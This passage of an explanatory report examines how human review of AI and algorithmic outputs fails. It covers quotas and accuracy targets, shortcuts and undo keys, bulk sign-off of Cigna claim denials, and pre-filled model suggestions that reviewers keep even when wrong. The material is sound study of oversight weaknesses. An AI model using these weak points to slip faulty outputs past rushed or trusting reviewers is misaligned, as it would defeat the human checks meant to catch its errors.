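An accuracy target doesn't always cancel out the effect of a quota, because reviewers who rush can often still get a passing score. The score counts every decision equally, and difficult items may be only a small part of the queue.

Suppose a reviewer has eight hours to review 1,500 items, 75 of them hard. Each easy item takes 12 seconds, and the reviewer gets 99% of them right. The reviewer can judge a hard item properly in three minutes, with a 90% chance of getting it right, or guess in five seconds, with a 50% chance.

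| | Time needed | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every item | 8 hours 30 minutes | 99% | 90% |
| Guesses the hard items | 4 hours 51 minutes | 97% | 50% |

In a hypothetical example, a reviewer who works carefully through every item misses the quota by half an hour, while one who guesses on the hard ones finishes more than three hours early and still beats a 95% accuracy target. The same thing can happen whenever hard items are rare and take far longer than easy ones. Skipping hard items can raise the accuracy score further, because auditors can only grade the decisions a reviewer made.

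When faults are rare, a reviewer can meet an accuracy target without judging any items, even the easy ones. If 3% of items are faulty, as in the first section's example, a reviewer who approves everything unread is 97% accurate. That exceeds a 95% target and meets the 97% target that one rater in Texas described to AWU-CWA and TechEquity.

Moderators who approved everything in their queue would usually miss an accuracy target, because users or software have already flagged the posts and many of them break the rules. The easy strategy is to follow the software's suggestions. If 95% of its flags are correct, a moderator who removes every flagged post scores 95% without improving on the software's decisions. Employers could discourage both strategies by setting a separate target for the catch rate. TSPA makes a similar point about posts that suggest an imminent risk of serious physical harm.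 It may be worth accepting several wrongful removals of such posts for each dangerous one that moderators would otherwise miss.

Another weakness is that the score measures agreement with an auditor, who may be wrong. For example, someone might post about being insulted by a stranger and repeat the slur the stranger used. The policy allows this, and the moderator knows it, but expects seven in ten auditors to notice the slur and mark the post as a violation. Removing the post then has a 70% chance of counting as correct, compared with 30% for leaving it up, so a moderator who fears losing the job will remove it.

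When reviewers guess what the auditor will say, it does no harm if auditors apply the policy well, and it may even make decisions more consistent. It does more damage when auditors are rushed or know less than the reviewer. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that someone without that expertise had marked their answer down. Managers often avoided the work of a proper appeal and advised people to raise their average by completing more tasks.

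Ratings of chatbot answers are especially hard to audit because reasonable people prefer different answers. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes comparing raters with an expert work poorly, and propose checking whether each rater is self-consistent. This avoids penalising someone for an unusual but sincere preference. However, a rater who always picked the longer answer would easily pass a consistency check used alone.

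High agreement can result from rushing. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of ways to measure agreement between annotators, warns that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements and may inflate agreement "for the wrong reasons". If rushed annotators all rely on the same obvious cue, such as an offensive word, they will agree with each other and with an auditor who is also rushed.

Reviewers can also use another AI to do their work. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relays a 404 Media report that several contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do the work of improving OpenAI's models. Schwartz does not say that deadlines were the reason, but using a chatbot would be an obvious way to meet a deadline.

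### Experiments on pay and deadlines

The evidence about working moderators and raters comes from interviews, a survey and personal accounts. Experiments better isolate the effect of a deadline or a payment scheme, but they mostly use simpler tasks and participants with less to lose, such as a small bonus rather than the money for rent. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed how researchers pay people in studies of decisions made with AI. Of 88 papers that described their payments, 47 combined a base payment with a bonus.

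Paying people more for harder items, which might be expected to reduce rushing, was associated with worse work in one experiment. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) had online workers draw boxes around objects in images. One group earned the same amount for every image, and another earned more for images with more objects. The researchers scored the boxes by how closely they overlapped the correct ones, with 100 as a perfect match. Workers on flat pay scored 73.7 and took an average of 183 seconds per task, while those on variable pay scored 69.1 and took 227 seconds. The gap in quality is about five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Simple rushing doesn't explain the gap well either, since the group with the worse boxes spent longer on each task.

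Workers who competed for pay were about twice as fast in *Beyond monetary incentives* (2019), a study of labelling names of people, places and other entities in tweets. They took about 4.7 seconds per entity in contests that paid only the fastest or best performers, compared with 9.7 seconds for ordinary workers. The time was almost the same whether the contest paid the top one, five or ten workers. But only the contests had an explicit time limit, which may have had more effect than the prizes. The faster times also don't show that the labels remained equally good.

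In *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, Lim, Larson and colleagues (2024) tested time limits more directly by randomly assigning 30 online workers to view photographs of dogs for 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds and then choose the breed from ten options. All the workers had first trained and passed an untimed test. Longer viewing improved accuracy with diminishing returns, as the previous section's model would predict. Combining several people's answers preserved label quality and identified photographs that needed longer viewing. Lim and colleagues therefore recommend time limits as a way to make pay fairer and more predictable.

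Lim and colleagues' result doesn't justify a five-minute limit for grading an essay. People can recognise a dog at a glance, and the experiment limited only how long they could view the photograph, not how long they could take to answer. Lim and colleagues also say that workers preferred shorter limits, but each person experienced only one limit, and the supporting scores came from a questionnaire about emotions, such as feeling interested or irritable. Yet *Counting on Consensus* cites the same experiment among its sources for saying that strict viewing limits reduce satisfaction. With only ten people per group, the experiment is weak evidence for either claim.

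Some schemes pay for accuracy instead of speed. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), 90 people compared chatbot answers and could earn a bonus worth half their base pay by getting every hidden check question right. The paper concludes that well-chosen check questions are better at identifying accurate annotators and "may better influence careful behavior". The second claim is rightly tentative, because a test that identifies careful people doesn't necessarily make anyone more careful.

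Another option is to reward speed only after the work has passed a quality check. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) used such a scheme to measure how long people need for office tasks. Two people did each task, and an expert checked their work. Anyone whose work failed scored zero and had to revise it. If both passed first time, the faster person earned two points and the slower one earned one, provided that the slower person took more than 1.3 times as long. Otherwise, they earned 1.5 points each, so finishing slightly faster earned nothing extra. The scheme removes the reward for careless speed, but it requires an expert to check every piece of work, which would be impractical for an employer whose reviewers each handle 1,500 items per shift.

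## Keyboard shortcuts, bulk approval and undo

A review screen makes some actions easier than others. Approving an item may take one key press while rejecting it means filling in a form. The evidence may already be in view or may take another click to open, and a mistaken decision may be easy or impossible to reverse. A few extra seconds matter little for a single item, but over hundreds of items a day they may lead a reviewer to check the evidence less often, reject fewer items or leave mistakes uncorrected.

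### What a shortcut saves

The keystroke-level model, which Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell published in 1980, predicts how long a practised user needs for a routine computer task. It divides the task into small steps and adds up a standard time for each. Pressing a key takes about 0.2 seconds, pointing at something with a mouse 1.1 seconds, and moving a hand between mouse and keyboard 0.4 seconds. Clicking an "approve" button therefore takes about 1.3 seconds, 1.1 seconds more than pressing a key.

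How much a shortcut raises a reviewer's output depends on how long the reviewer spends reading:

| Reading time per item | Items per hour with the mouse | Items per hour with a key | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 1,091 | 1,636 | 50% |
| 10 seconds | 319 | 353 | 11% |
| 60 seconds | 59 | 60 | 2% |

Shortcuts are therefore valuable for labelling simple images but make almost no difference when checking clinical notes. The Indian moderators who review 1,500 items per shift fall in between. Saving 1.1 seconds on each item would free about 27 minutes per shift, which they could spend on difficult posts unless their employer raised the quota.

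The model assumes that the user makes no mistakes, so it can't predict whether a shortcut leads people to answer before they have finished looking. Few experiments have isolated the effect of shortcuts in annotation tools. Brants, Skut and Krenn describe a tool for marking the grammatical structure of German newspaper sentences in *Tagging Grammatical Functions* (1997). They considered the keyboard most efficient for assigning categories and the mouse most efficient for rearranging the structure, so they designed the tool to be used with one hand on each.

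The average time per sentence fell from four minutes to three when software began to fill in some of the labels. It fell again, to two minutes, after Brants and colleagues both automated more of the labelling and improved the interface. Shortcuts alone would have had to replace about 55 mouse selections per sentence to save that second minute, and the sentences averaged about 20 words, so automation probably accounted for much of the saving. The paper doesn't compare the errors people made with keys and with the mouse.

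### Pressing the key too soon

In a queue where nearly every item is sound, the reviewer presses the same key over and over. After enough repetitions, pressing that key becomes automatic, and the reviewer has to hold back to answer differently. In the drift-diffusion model, this would correspond to a running total of evidence that starts close to the boundary for approval. The reviewer may then approve an item and realise a moment later that it was faulty.

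In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) tested how many misses happen this way. They had 20 young adults search displays of 3 to 18 grey, partly blurred objects for a tool, such as a hammer or an axe. Participants pressed the slash key if they saw a tool and Z if they didn't. The keys are at opposite ends of the keyboard, so hitting a neighbouring key by accident can't explain the misses. Participants could look for as long as they liked, but the display vanished when they answered, and the next appeared half a second later.

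Ten of the participants could also reverse their last answer by pressing Escape during the next display if they realised it was wrong. Everyone saw 200 displays of which half contained a tool, 200 of which 10% did, and 1,000 of which 2% did. Participants knew roughly how common tools would be, but nobody told them whether their answers were right.

The table gives the share of tools that each group missed. For the group with the correction key, it shows the misses before and after people's corrections.

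| Displays with a tool | No correction key | Correction key, first answers | Correction key, final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

When tools were rare, both groups initially missed similar shares of them. People with the correction key then corrected well over half of their misses from memory, since the display had gone. Of all corrections, 94% reversed a miss. False alarms stayed below 0.1% in both groups when tools were rare, so people weren't just reporting more tools.

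The response times of people without the correction key fit the same explanation. These people answered 231 milliseconds faster on displays leading up to a miss than on those leading up to a catch. Straight after a miss, they were 161 milliseconds slower than just before it, although they had received no feedback. They apparently noticed some of their mistakes but could not correct them.

In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, rarity raised misses significantly less in the group that had a key for correcting answers (p = 0.015), which is evidence that the key helped. They conclude that rarity does not affect the error rate when people can correct their answers, but this is too strong, because misses in that group still rose from 4% to 10%. The increase was not statistically significant, but a group of ten is too small to rule out a real one.

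### When undo doesn't help

An undo key can help only people who have noticed the fault. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, summarise later research that found this limit. In simple searches with few objects, letting people correct their answers or making them wait before answering removed the extra misses. In harder searches, such as those Van Wert and colleagues reported in 2009, misses remained high even when people could reverse an answer or had to confirm it. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* also describes the benefit of correction in difficult tasks as marginal.

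Slowing people down has also had mixed results. In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for rare targets and penalized them with "speeding tickets" for answering too fast. People slowed down but still missed many of the targets, which suggests that haste wasn't the main cause.

Fleck and Mitroff offer three reasons why slowing people down might not have worked. People had the second task of keeping track of their own speed. They could also avoid a ticket by waiting before they started to search, and the delay may have been too short to overcome the habit of answering "absent". The objection about waiting applies equally to minimum reading times for reviewers. But none of these objections explains why the correction key also failed in harder searches. People in those searches had probably often not seen the target at all.

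Undo should therefore help most in fast, repetitive work where people recognise faults at once. Participants in the tool search averaged less than three seconds per display. Fleck and Mitroff note that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and read fewer than 100 in a day, and they doubt that hasty key presses cause many misses there. Baggage screeners work at a pace closer to the tool search, taking three to five seconds per bag, though their images and motives differ from the participants'. Among AI outputs, image labels and short approval prompts resemble the tool search more than a clinical note does, and a doctor who hasn't noticed that a note leaves out an allergy has no reason to press undo.

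A confirmation step is a slower way to catch slips than an undo key, which takes a fraction of a second and is pressed only when someone needs it. Chen and Howe had people search for a rotated letter T on a noisy background and confirm every answer, with the option of going back to the image. In their first experiment, people changed 2.8% of their answers, or about one in 36. If each confirmation takes a 1.3-second click, that is roughly 46 seconds of clicking for every changed answer. The experiment had no group without confirmation, so it doesn't show how much the step improved accuracy. Reviewers may also come to press "approve" and "confirm" as a single movement, and the step would then catch even fewer slips.

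Undo works only while a decision is reversible, as when an annotator changes a label the next day. It can't recall an email that an agent has already sent. Software could hold approved actions for a short time before carrying them out. Participants in the tool search had to correct an answer before finishing the next display, usually within a few seconds, so even a brief delay might catch similar slips.

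### Having to uncover the evidence

Some screens hide part of the evidence on purpose. Blurring violent images is one way to protect content moderators from the lasting psychological harm these images can cause. Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, tested whether moderators could still judge blurred images correctly. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, each classified nine images as sexual, graphic, safe or other.

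The experiment compared six screens. One showed the images unblurred, and two applied a medium or strong blur that workers could not remove. The other three started with the strong blur but let workers reduce it with a slider, clear small areas permanently by clicking, or reveal small areas temporarily by hovering over them.

| Screen | Change in accuracy compared with no blur |
|---|---|
| Fixed medium blur | −11.5 percentage points |
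| Fixed strong blur | −26.9 points |
| Slider | −4.5 points (not significant) |
| Click to reveal | −1.6 points (not significant) |
| Hover to reveal | +0.4 points (not significant) |

Workers were much less accurate when the blurring was fixed, but lost little or no accuracy when they could lift it. Completion times did not differ significantly between the screens, even though the click version required far more clicks than the others. The extra clicking can still be tiring. When asked to imagine doing the work as a job, 51% of the people who had to click said it would leave them emotionally drained, compared with 40% of those who saw unblurred images and 18% of those who hovered. Das and colleagues recommend the hover version.

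These were short sessions with clear-cut images, and the workers were not professional moderators. An earlier test with Google's own moderators found that blurring irritated them, even though they could see the original by hovering. Workers who are comfortable with a screen for nine images may find it annoying over a whole shift.

The result also depends on people knowing that something is hidden. Workers can see that an image is blurred, so they will uncover more of it if they can't tell what it shows. But a collapsed log or a one-line summary of an agent's action can look complete. In the invoice example from the first section, the request to send report.csv gave the user no reason to open the file and discover the raw data inside. Putting evidence behind a click may therefore work well for unclear images but badly for faults in something that looks finished.

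### Fifty denials in ten seconds

Bulk approval lets a reviewer sign off a batch with one action, without looking at each item. This is reasonable when the items are identical, such as 500 copies of the same spam image, because examining one is as good as examining all of them. When the items differ, the reviewer can check a random sample, but many faults may go undetected. Someone who finds no faults in 50 items out of 1,000 can be about 95% confident that the fault rate is below 6%, so the batch could still contain dozens of faulty items.

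Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) report in *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, signed off batches of denials without opening the patients' files. Their investigation for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum found that an algorithm first flagged claims in which the diagnosis did not match the tests or procedures that Cigna considered acceptable for it. In the terms used here, each item was a proposed denial, and a fault was a claim that Cigna should have paid.

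Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. This is slightly less than the keystroke-level model's estimate for a single mouse click. Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* quotes a former Cigna doctor as saying, "We literally click and submit." The doctor said it took ten seconds to do 50 claims, which is 0.2 seconds each, or about the time it takes to press one key.

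One medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month. At one minute each, that would have taken 1,000 hours, and the longest month has 744. Unlike the high approval rates in the first section, these figures are strong evidence of rubber-stamping, because nobody can examine a medical claim in a second without opening the file. They don't show how many of the denials were wrong, because the algorithm could have been right about most of the mismatches even if the doctors didn't check them.

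Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims that arrived with the correct diagnosis codes. Faster payment of matching claims is a benefit, but it doesn't explain why a doctor should sign the denial of a claim without reading it. Becker's reports that many states require medical directors to review patient files.

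Patients could appeal, but that left the work of correcting mistakes to them. Former employees told Rucker and colleagues that Cigna knew many patients would pay a bill to avoid appealing. PBS reports that, according to federal data, American insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and customers appealed about 0.2% of them. With so few appeals, a company could make many wrong decisions and learn of very few.

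According to ProPublica, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Cigna about the system after the investigation. Her letter raised the possibility that policyholders were paying for care that their insurance should have covered. It cited a reversal rate of about 80% for another kind of denial, in which an insurer refuses permission before a procedure. Rodgers was right to make the comparison with Cigna's claims conditional, because the figure does not come from the bulk system and does not measure its error rate.

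### The effort of disagreeing

On many screens, reviewers can approve an item with one key but are asked for a reason when they reject it. Suppose rejecting means clicking "reject", opening a list of reasons, choosing one, typing a 40-character comment and clicking "submit". The keystroke-level model gives 5.2 seconds for the four clicks, 8 for the typing and 0.8 for moving a hand to the keyboard and back. The total is 14 seconds, excluding the time needed to think of a comment, compared with 0.2 for approval.

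A reviewer who wants to save time will then need to be surer of a fault before rejecting an item. Let e be the extra seconds that rejection takes, and let L be the number of seconds of work that the reviewer would accept to avoid one wrong decision. If missed faults and false alarms matter equally to the reviewer, rejecting is worth the effort only when the probability of a fault is above

½ + e ÷ 2L

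When approving and rejecting take equal effort, e is zero and the reviewer rejects any item that is more likely to be faulty than sound. When e is 13.8 seconds and L is 20, the reviewer rejects an item only if the probability that it is faulty exceeds about 85%. A strict quota makes each second more valuable, which lowers L. Once L drops to 13.8, the reviewer approves everything, including items that are certainly faulty.

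Real reviewers don't calculate like this, and the numbers are invented, but the formula shows how a form can stop people from objecting to faults they see. In signal detection terms, the form raises reviewers' threshold for objecting (c) without changing their ability to detect faults (d′), so training them to recognise faults would be a poor remedy.

The easier option isn't always approval. On the Indian platform described earlier, removing a post was quicker than making it less visible, and at Cigna the easy action was to deny the claim. The people affected by these decisions had no say in which option was easier.

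In 2014, Polish job centres began using a computer system that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. Officials could change the category, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Poland abandoned the system in 2019. As with the Spanish police and VioGén, the low figure alone doesn't prove rubber-stamping. It also doesn't show how much the effort of making a change mattered compared with other possible reasons for leaving the category alone, such as trust in the computer or fear of having to defend the decision to a manager.

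An employer could make approving an item as much work as rejecting it by requiring a written reason for approvals, as it does for rejections. But a reviewer with 1,500 items per shift would need more than three hours to type 40 characters for each, and most reviewers would soon paste in the same sentence. Letting reviewers reject an item with one key and collecting the reasons later, perhaps only for a sample of rejections, would take less time, but reviewers might then also reject more items that are sound.

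## Pre-filled answers and default options

Some review screens open with an answer already filled in by a model, such as a label for a post or a category for a scan, and the reviewer only has to change what is wrong. This can save effort and prevent mistakes the reviewer would have made alone, provided the model is usually right. But reviewers often keep the model's wrong answers, even on items they might have got right on a blank form.

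### From suggestion to automatic outcome

The mildest way to present a machine's answer is as a suggestion beside the item. The screen might show "Suggested label: harassment" but leave every box empty, so the reviewer must choose one. With a pre-filled answer, the harassment box is already ticked, and pressing "next" confirms it. Some systems go further, acting on the machine's answer if nobody intervenes. A platform might take down a flagged post after 24 hours unless a moderator decides to keep it. Both the ticked box and the automatic takedown are called "defaults" because each stands unless someone changes it.

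The more the system does by itself, the less its records show about the reviewer. A reviewer who ticks an empty box has at least made a choice, but one who presses "next" on a pre-filled form may have agreed with the answer or may not have read it. When the system removes a post automatically, possibly nobody has read it. If moderators open a random half of the flagged posts before the deadline, they will on average catch at most half of the wrongful takedowns, however carefully they judge the posts they open.

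### Why people keep the default

Most research on defaults is about consumers and citizens making choices such as which pension plan to have or whether to donate their organs. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results from 73,675 participants. In yes-or-no choices, people were on average 27 percentage points more likely to end up with an option if they had to opt out of it than if they had to opt in. The effect varied a great deal. It was clearly positive in 46 sets, unclear in ten and negative in two.

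Psychologists usually give three reasons why defaults hold:

- **Effort.** Keeping the default takes less work than changing it.
- **Implied endorsement.** People take the default as a recommendation from whoever designed the form.
- **Reference point.** People treat the default as what they already have and judge the alternatives as departures from it. Since losses tend to weigh more heavily than gains, the alternatives look worse than they would on a blank form.

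Reviewers may keep a pre-filled answer to save a few clicks, because they assume the company would not pre-fill answers from a bad model, or because they feel that changing an answer needs more justification than keeping it. All three reasons can affect the same reviewer, but they call for different remedies. Making an answer as quick to change as to keep only addresses the effort, while telling reviewers how often the model is wrong weakens the assumption that the model is good. A blank form removes the default, but also any help it gave.

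To find out which reasons for following defaults matter most, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two people rate how strongly each study's design would have triggered each reason. Defaults had larger effects where the design implied an endorsement or made the default look like the status quo. The effort needed to change the default made no detectable difference, but it rarely varied much in these studies, and Jachimowicz and colleagues urge caution about this result. Effort varies more in real systems. Chile, for instance, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box and later required a notarised statement.

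*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that varied the effort needed to mark an AI's answer as incorrect. In it, 2,784 online workers checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors in some of them. All the workers marked each figure as correct or incorrect, but a randomly chosen half also had to type the right value whenever they marked one as incorrect.

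The people who had to type rejected fewer of both the wrong figures and the right ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but this difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, time spent and other characteristics. The extra effort therefore seems to have raised people's threshold for objecting, as the previous section's formula predicts, without making them less accurate overall. The same shift would be harmful wherever missing a fault is much worse than raising a false alarm.

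Measuring the effect of a default also requires knowing what people choose without one. White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, recounts a study in which 82% of participants chose to be organ donors when donation was the default, and 42% did when not donating was the default. When there was no default and everyone had to choose, 79% chose to donate. Compared with having no default, the default in favour of donation raised the share of donors by only 3 percentage points, while the default against it nearly halved that share. A company could run the same test by giving reviewers a blank form for a random share of their items.

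Choosing whether to donate expresses a preference, but the items a reviewer checks often have a correct answer. Keeping the default can therefore be a good strategy if the AI is right often enough.

### When suggestions beat working alone

Let p be the share of the machine's suggestions that are correct. Let c be the chance that the reviewer keeps a correct suggestion, and r the chance that the reviewer repairs a wrong one. The accuracy of the reviewed answers is then

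accuracy = pc + (1 − p)r

If the same reviewer would reach an accuracy of u on a blank form, suggestions help when pc + (1 − p)r is greater than u. As long as reviewers are likelier to keep a correct suggestion than to repair a wrong one, this rearranges to

p > (u − r) ÷ (c − r)

Suppose a reviewer is right 80% of the time alone, keeps 98% of correct suggestions and repairs 30% of wrong ones. The machine's break-even accuracy is (0.80 − 0.30) ÷ (0.98 − 0.30), or about 74%. Suggestions from a less accurate machine would make this reviewer less accurate, and suggestions from a more accurate one would help. The table shows what happens to 1,000 items at different levels of machine accuracy.

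| Machine's accuracy | Accuracy after review | Machine errors left in place | Correct suggestions spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70.8% | 280 | 12 |
| 74% | 80.3% | 182 | 15 |
| 85% | 87.8% | 105 | 17 |
| 95% | 94.6% | 35 | 19 |

If the machine is right 95% of the time, 54 errors remain after review, compared with 200 if the reviewer had worked alone. Of those 54, 35 are machine errors that the reviewer did not correct. A model trained on the reviewed answers would learn many of the mistakes that the review was supposed to remove.

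The last row also shows that review lowered accuracy from 95% to 94.6%, because the reviewer corrected 15 errors but changed 19 correct answers to wrong ones. Review improves on the machine's accuracy only when p is below r ÷ (r + 1 − c), which is about 94% here. With these invented numbers, the reviewer and machine together outperform either one alone only if the machine is right between 74% and 94% of the time. The formula counts every error equally, but review would still be worthwhile if the 15 corrected errors were dangerous and the 19 new ones trivial.

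The value of r depends heavily on the kind of error. In the emissions experiment, people caught 82% of the wrong figures that contained a misspelt or invented number, about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category, and only 31% of those that broke the accounting rules explained at the bottom of the screen. If people had corrected every error they caught, and u and c were as above, the break-even point would be 14% for figures from the wrong year or category and 73% for violations of the rules. A machine that makes obvious mistakes can therefore be wrong most of the time without reducing accuracy, although correcting them all might take longer than starting from a blank form.

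Machines also tend to make mistakes on difficult items, which reviewers might get wrong even without a suggestion. Comparing r with a reviewer's accuracy on ordinary items would then exaggerate the harm suggestions do. A fair test must compare accuracy on the same items with and without a suggestion.

Reviewers may also check more carefully when they think the machine is poor. In *Pre-annotation Matters*, a study of texts in an Alsatian dialect, Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff found that annotators adapted their correction effort to the perceived quality of the machine's labels. Beck and colleagues looked for a similar effect by making the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong. This did not change how people handled the next seven, perhaps because three items were too few to change their opinion of the machine.

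People's general attitude to AI mattered more. Those who viewed it favourably missed more of the wrong figures, and sceptics were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues therefore recommend measuring reviewers' attitudes and choosing a varied group. However, four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the score were wrong, so distrust was bound to raise scores. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the sceptics' extra false alarms might outweigh their extra catches.

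### Correcting a machine's tags

Some of the best results for machine suggestions come from linguistics, where annotators label each word in a text by part of speech, such as noun or verb. *First Steps Towards An Annotated Database of American English* (Marcus, Santorini and Magerman, 1990) compared annotators who tagged text by hand with annotators who corrected an automatic tagger's output. Correcting was faster, more consistent and more accurate.

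*Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%* describes an early experiment in which two annotators were much more consistent when they corrected machine tags than when they tagged the same text by hand. They disagreed on 7.2% of the words when tagging by hand and 4.1% when correcting machine tags, or 3.5% without one difficult text. Accuracy also improved, which makes the result convincing. Lower disagreement alone would prove little, because two people who both leave a wrong tag in place agree with each other.

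Twenty years later, Fort and Sagot (2010), in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, had parts of the same collection of texts annotated again, both from scratch and starting from various kinds of machine tags. They confirmed the gain in quality and found that even a fairly inaccurate tagger could speed up the work. They also found biases that they thought annotation projects should take into account. According to Beck and colleagues' summary of the findings, people working from scratch make mostly random errors, while the errors left after people correct a machine's tags are more systematic.

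For some purposes, systematic errors are worse than a larger number of random ones. If five annotators each make different mistakes, a majority vote will remove most of them, but not a mistake that all five accepted from the same pre-filled answer. A model trained on the resulting labels may learn the systematic error as a rule.

Lingren and colleagues reported favourable results in 2012 and 2014 from using machine suggestions to annotate clinical text. Beck and colleagues object that such studies often judge quality by how much annotators agree, which overstates quality if all the annotators saw the same suggestions. This is a reason to doubt the size of any gain in quality, but not the savings in time. Mikulová and colleagues also found in 2023 that machine suggestions reduced the time and cost of annotation.

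Pre-filled answers suit part-of-speech tagging. The annotators have detailed rules, the tagger is usually right, and someone who knows the rules can easily spot a noun labelled as a verb. Both p and r in the formula are therefore likely to be high. Either may be lower when the machine suggests what a speaker meant or how suspicious a shadow on a scan looks.

### Labels that follow the model

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested suggestions on a task on which reasonable people disagree. They recruited 410 online workers, who made more than 7,000 annotations. In the main experiment, workers read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about the COVID-19 pandemic and chose which of 20 labels applied, such as "Family & Friends" as an influence on a health decision. Five people labelled each excerpt on each version of the screen.

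One group saw no suggestions. A second saw GPT-4's labels listed as text below the excerpt, under the heading "Suggested tags". A third saw the same list with a note that it came from AI. A fourth saw GPT-4's labels highlighted in colour among the answer options. Schroeder and colleagues sometimes call this version "pre-filled", but it seems to fall between a suggestion and a ticked box.

Workers took longer with suggestions than without them. They averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions, 78 with the text list, 79 when the list mentioned AI, and 66 with the highlighted labels. The groups with suggestions also had to rate how helpful these were, which may explain the extra time, so the experiment doesn't show that suggestions slow people down. Workers with highlighted labels were 12 seconds faster than those with the text list, and both groups answered the extra question. They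 may have spent less time finding each suggested label among the options, or less time thinking about whether it applied.

The suggestions had a much clearer effect on the labels. The table shows what share of GPT-4's labels the workers also chose.

| Workers who chose the label | No suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
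| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

Unanimous support was highest, at 38%, when the screen highlighted the labels. Workers who saw suggestions also felt they understood the task better and were more confident in their answers.

This doesn't prove that GPT-4's suggestions caused the workers to make mistakes, because there was no independent set of correct answers. With 20 labels to consider, people working without suggestions may have overlooked some that a suggestion would have brought to mind. Schroeder and colleagues also mixed in test questions to check whether workers understood the task. About 12% of the answers to these were wrong, with no significant difference between the groups, so the workers had not simply stopped reading. But nearly everyone had agreed on the test questions in a pilot, and a suggestion is likely to sway people most when they are unsure.

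Whichever explanation is right, the reviewed labels are no longer a fair test of the model. Developers often score a model with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that match the human answer key) and recall (the share of labels in the key that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

GPT-4 had an F1 score of 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match, when the answer key came from people who had worked alone, and 0.79 when it came from people who had seen GPT-4's labels as text. GPT-4's labels were identical both times. The score for Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. A company that scored a model against labels its staff had made by checking the model's own labels would therefore report a much better result for the same performance.

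The suggestions also changed what the conversations appeared to be about. People working alone labelled only four excerpts as showing that someone had based a health decision on data, but with GPT-4's text suggestions they labelled 19. A health department reading the second set of labels could easily conclude that statistics persuade many more people than the first set suggests.

Experts can be influenced in the same way. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four specialists in international policy assigned topics to paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Each worked on one interview without help and on another with GPT-4's topics already marked in the text. Their agreement with GPT-4, corrected for chance, was 44% without the suggestions and 72% with them. Agreement was higher with the suggestions than without them for every expert and every interview.

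Unlike the online workers, these experts were much faster with suggestions, averaging 225 words a minute compared with 96 without them. These averages exclude one expert who was interrupted. Choi and colleagues used long interviews with dozens of paragraphs, which are slow to mark up from scratch, so suggestions could save more time. The four experts also didn't have to answer an extra question about the suggestions. With so few people and documents, the size of the gain is uncertain.

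In an earlier stage of the study, two of the experts drew up a list of topics with GPT-4's help, mostly regrouping or deleting its proposals, while the other two started from scratch. All four then agreed on a final list of 20 topics, five of which GPT-4 had missed entirely. One was policing and surveillance, which the experts defended firmly although it took up only a small part of the interviews. A missing topic is harder to spot than a bad one, as with omissions from a clinical note.

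### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In medical imaging, researchers can check suggestions against a known diagnosis. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

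The table shows how often radiologists chose the correct category. The last column applies the formula to the 40 mammograms, with 70% of the suggestions correct.

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong | Calculated overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

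When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists still chose the wrong category more than half the time, but they were more than twice as likely as inexperienced radiologists to choose the right one. When the suggestion was correct, all three experience groups performed almost equally well. A hospital that looked only at cases the AI got right would therefore have trouble telling its best readers from its beginners.

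Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category. Such an error can lead to needless tests for a healthy woman.

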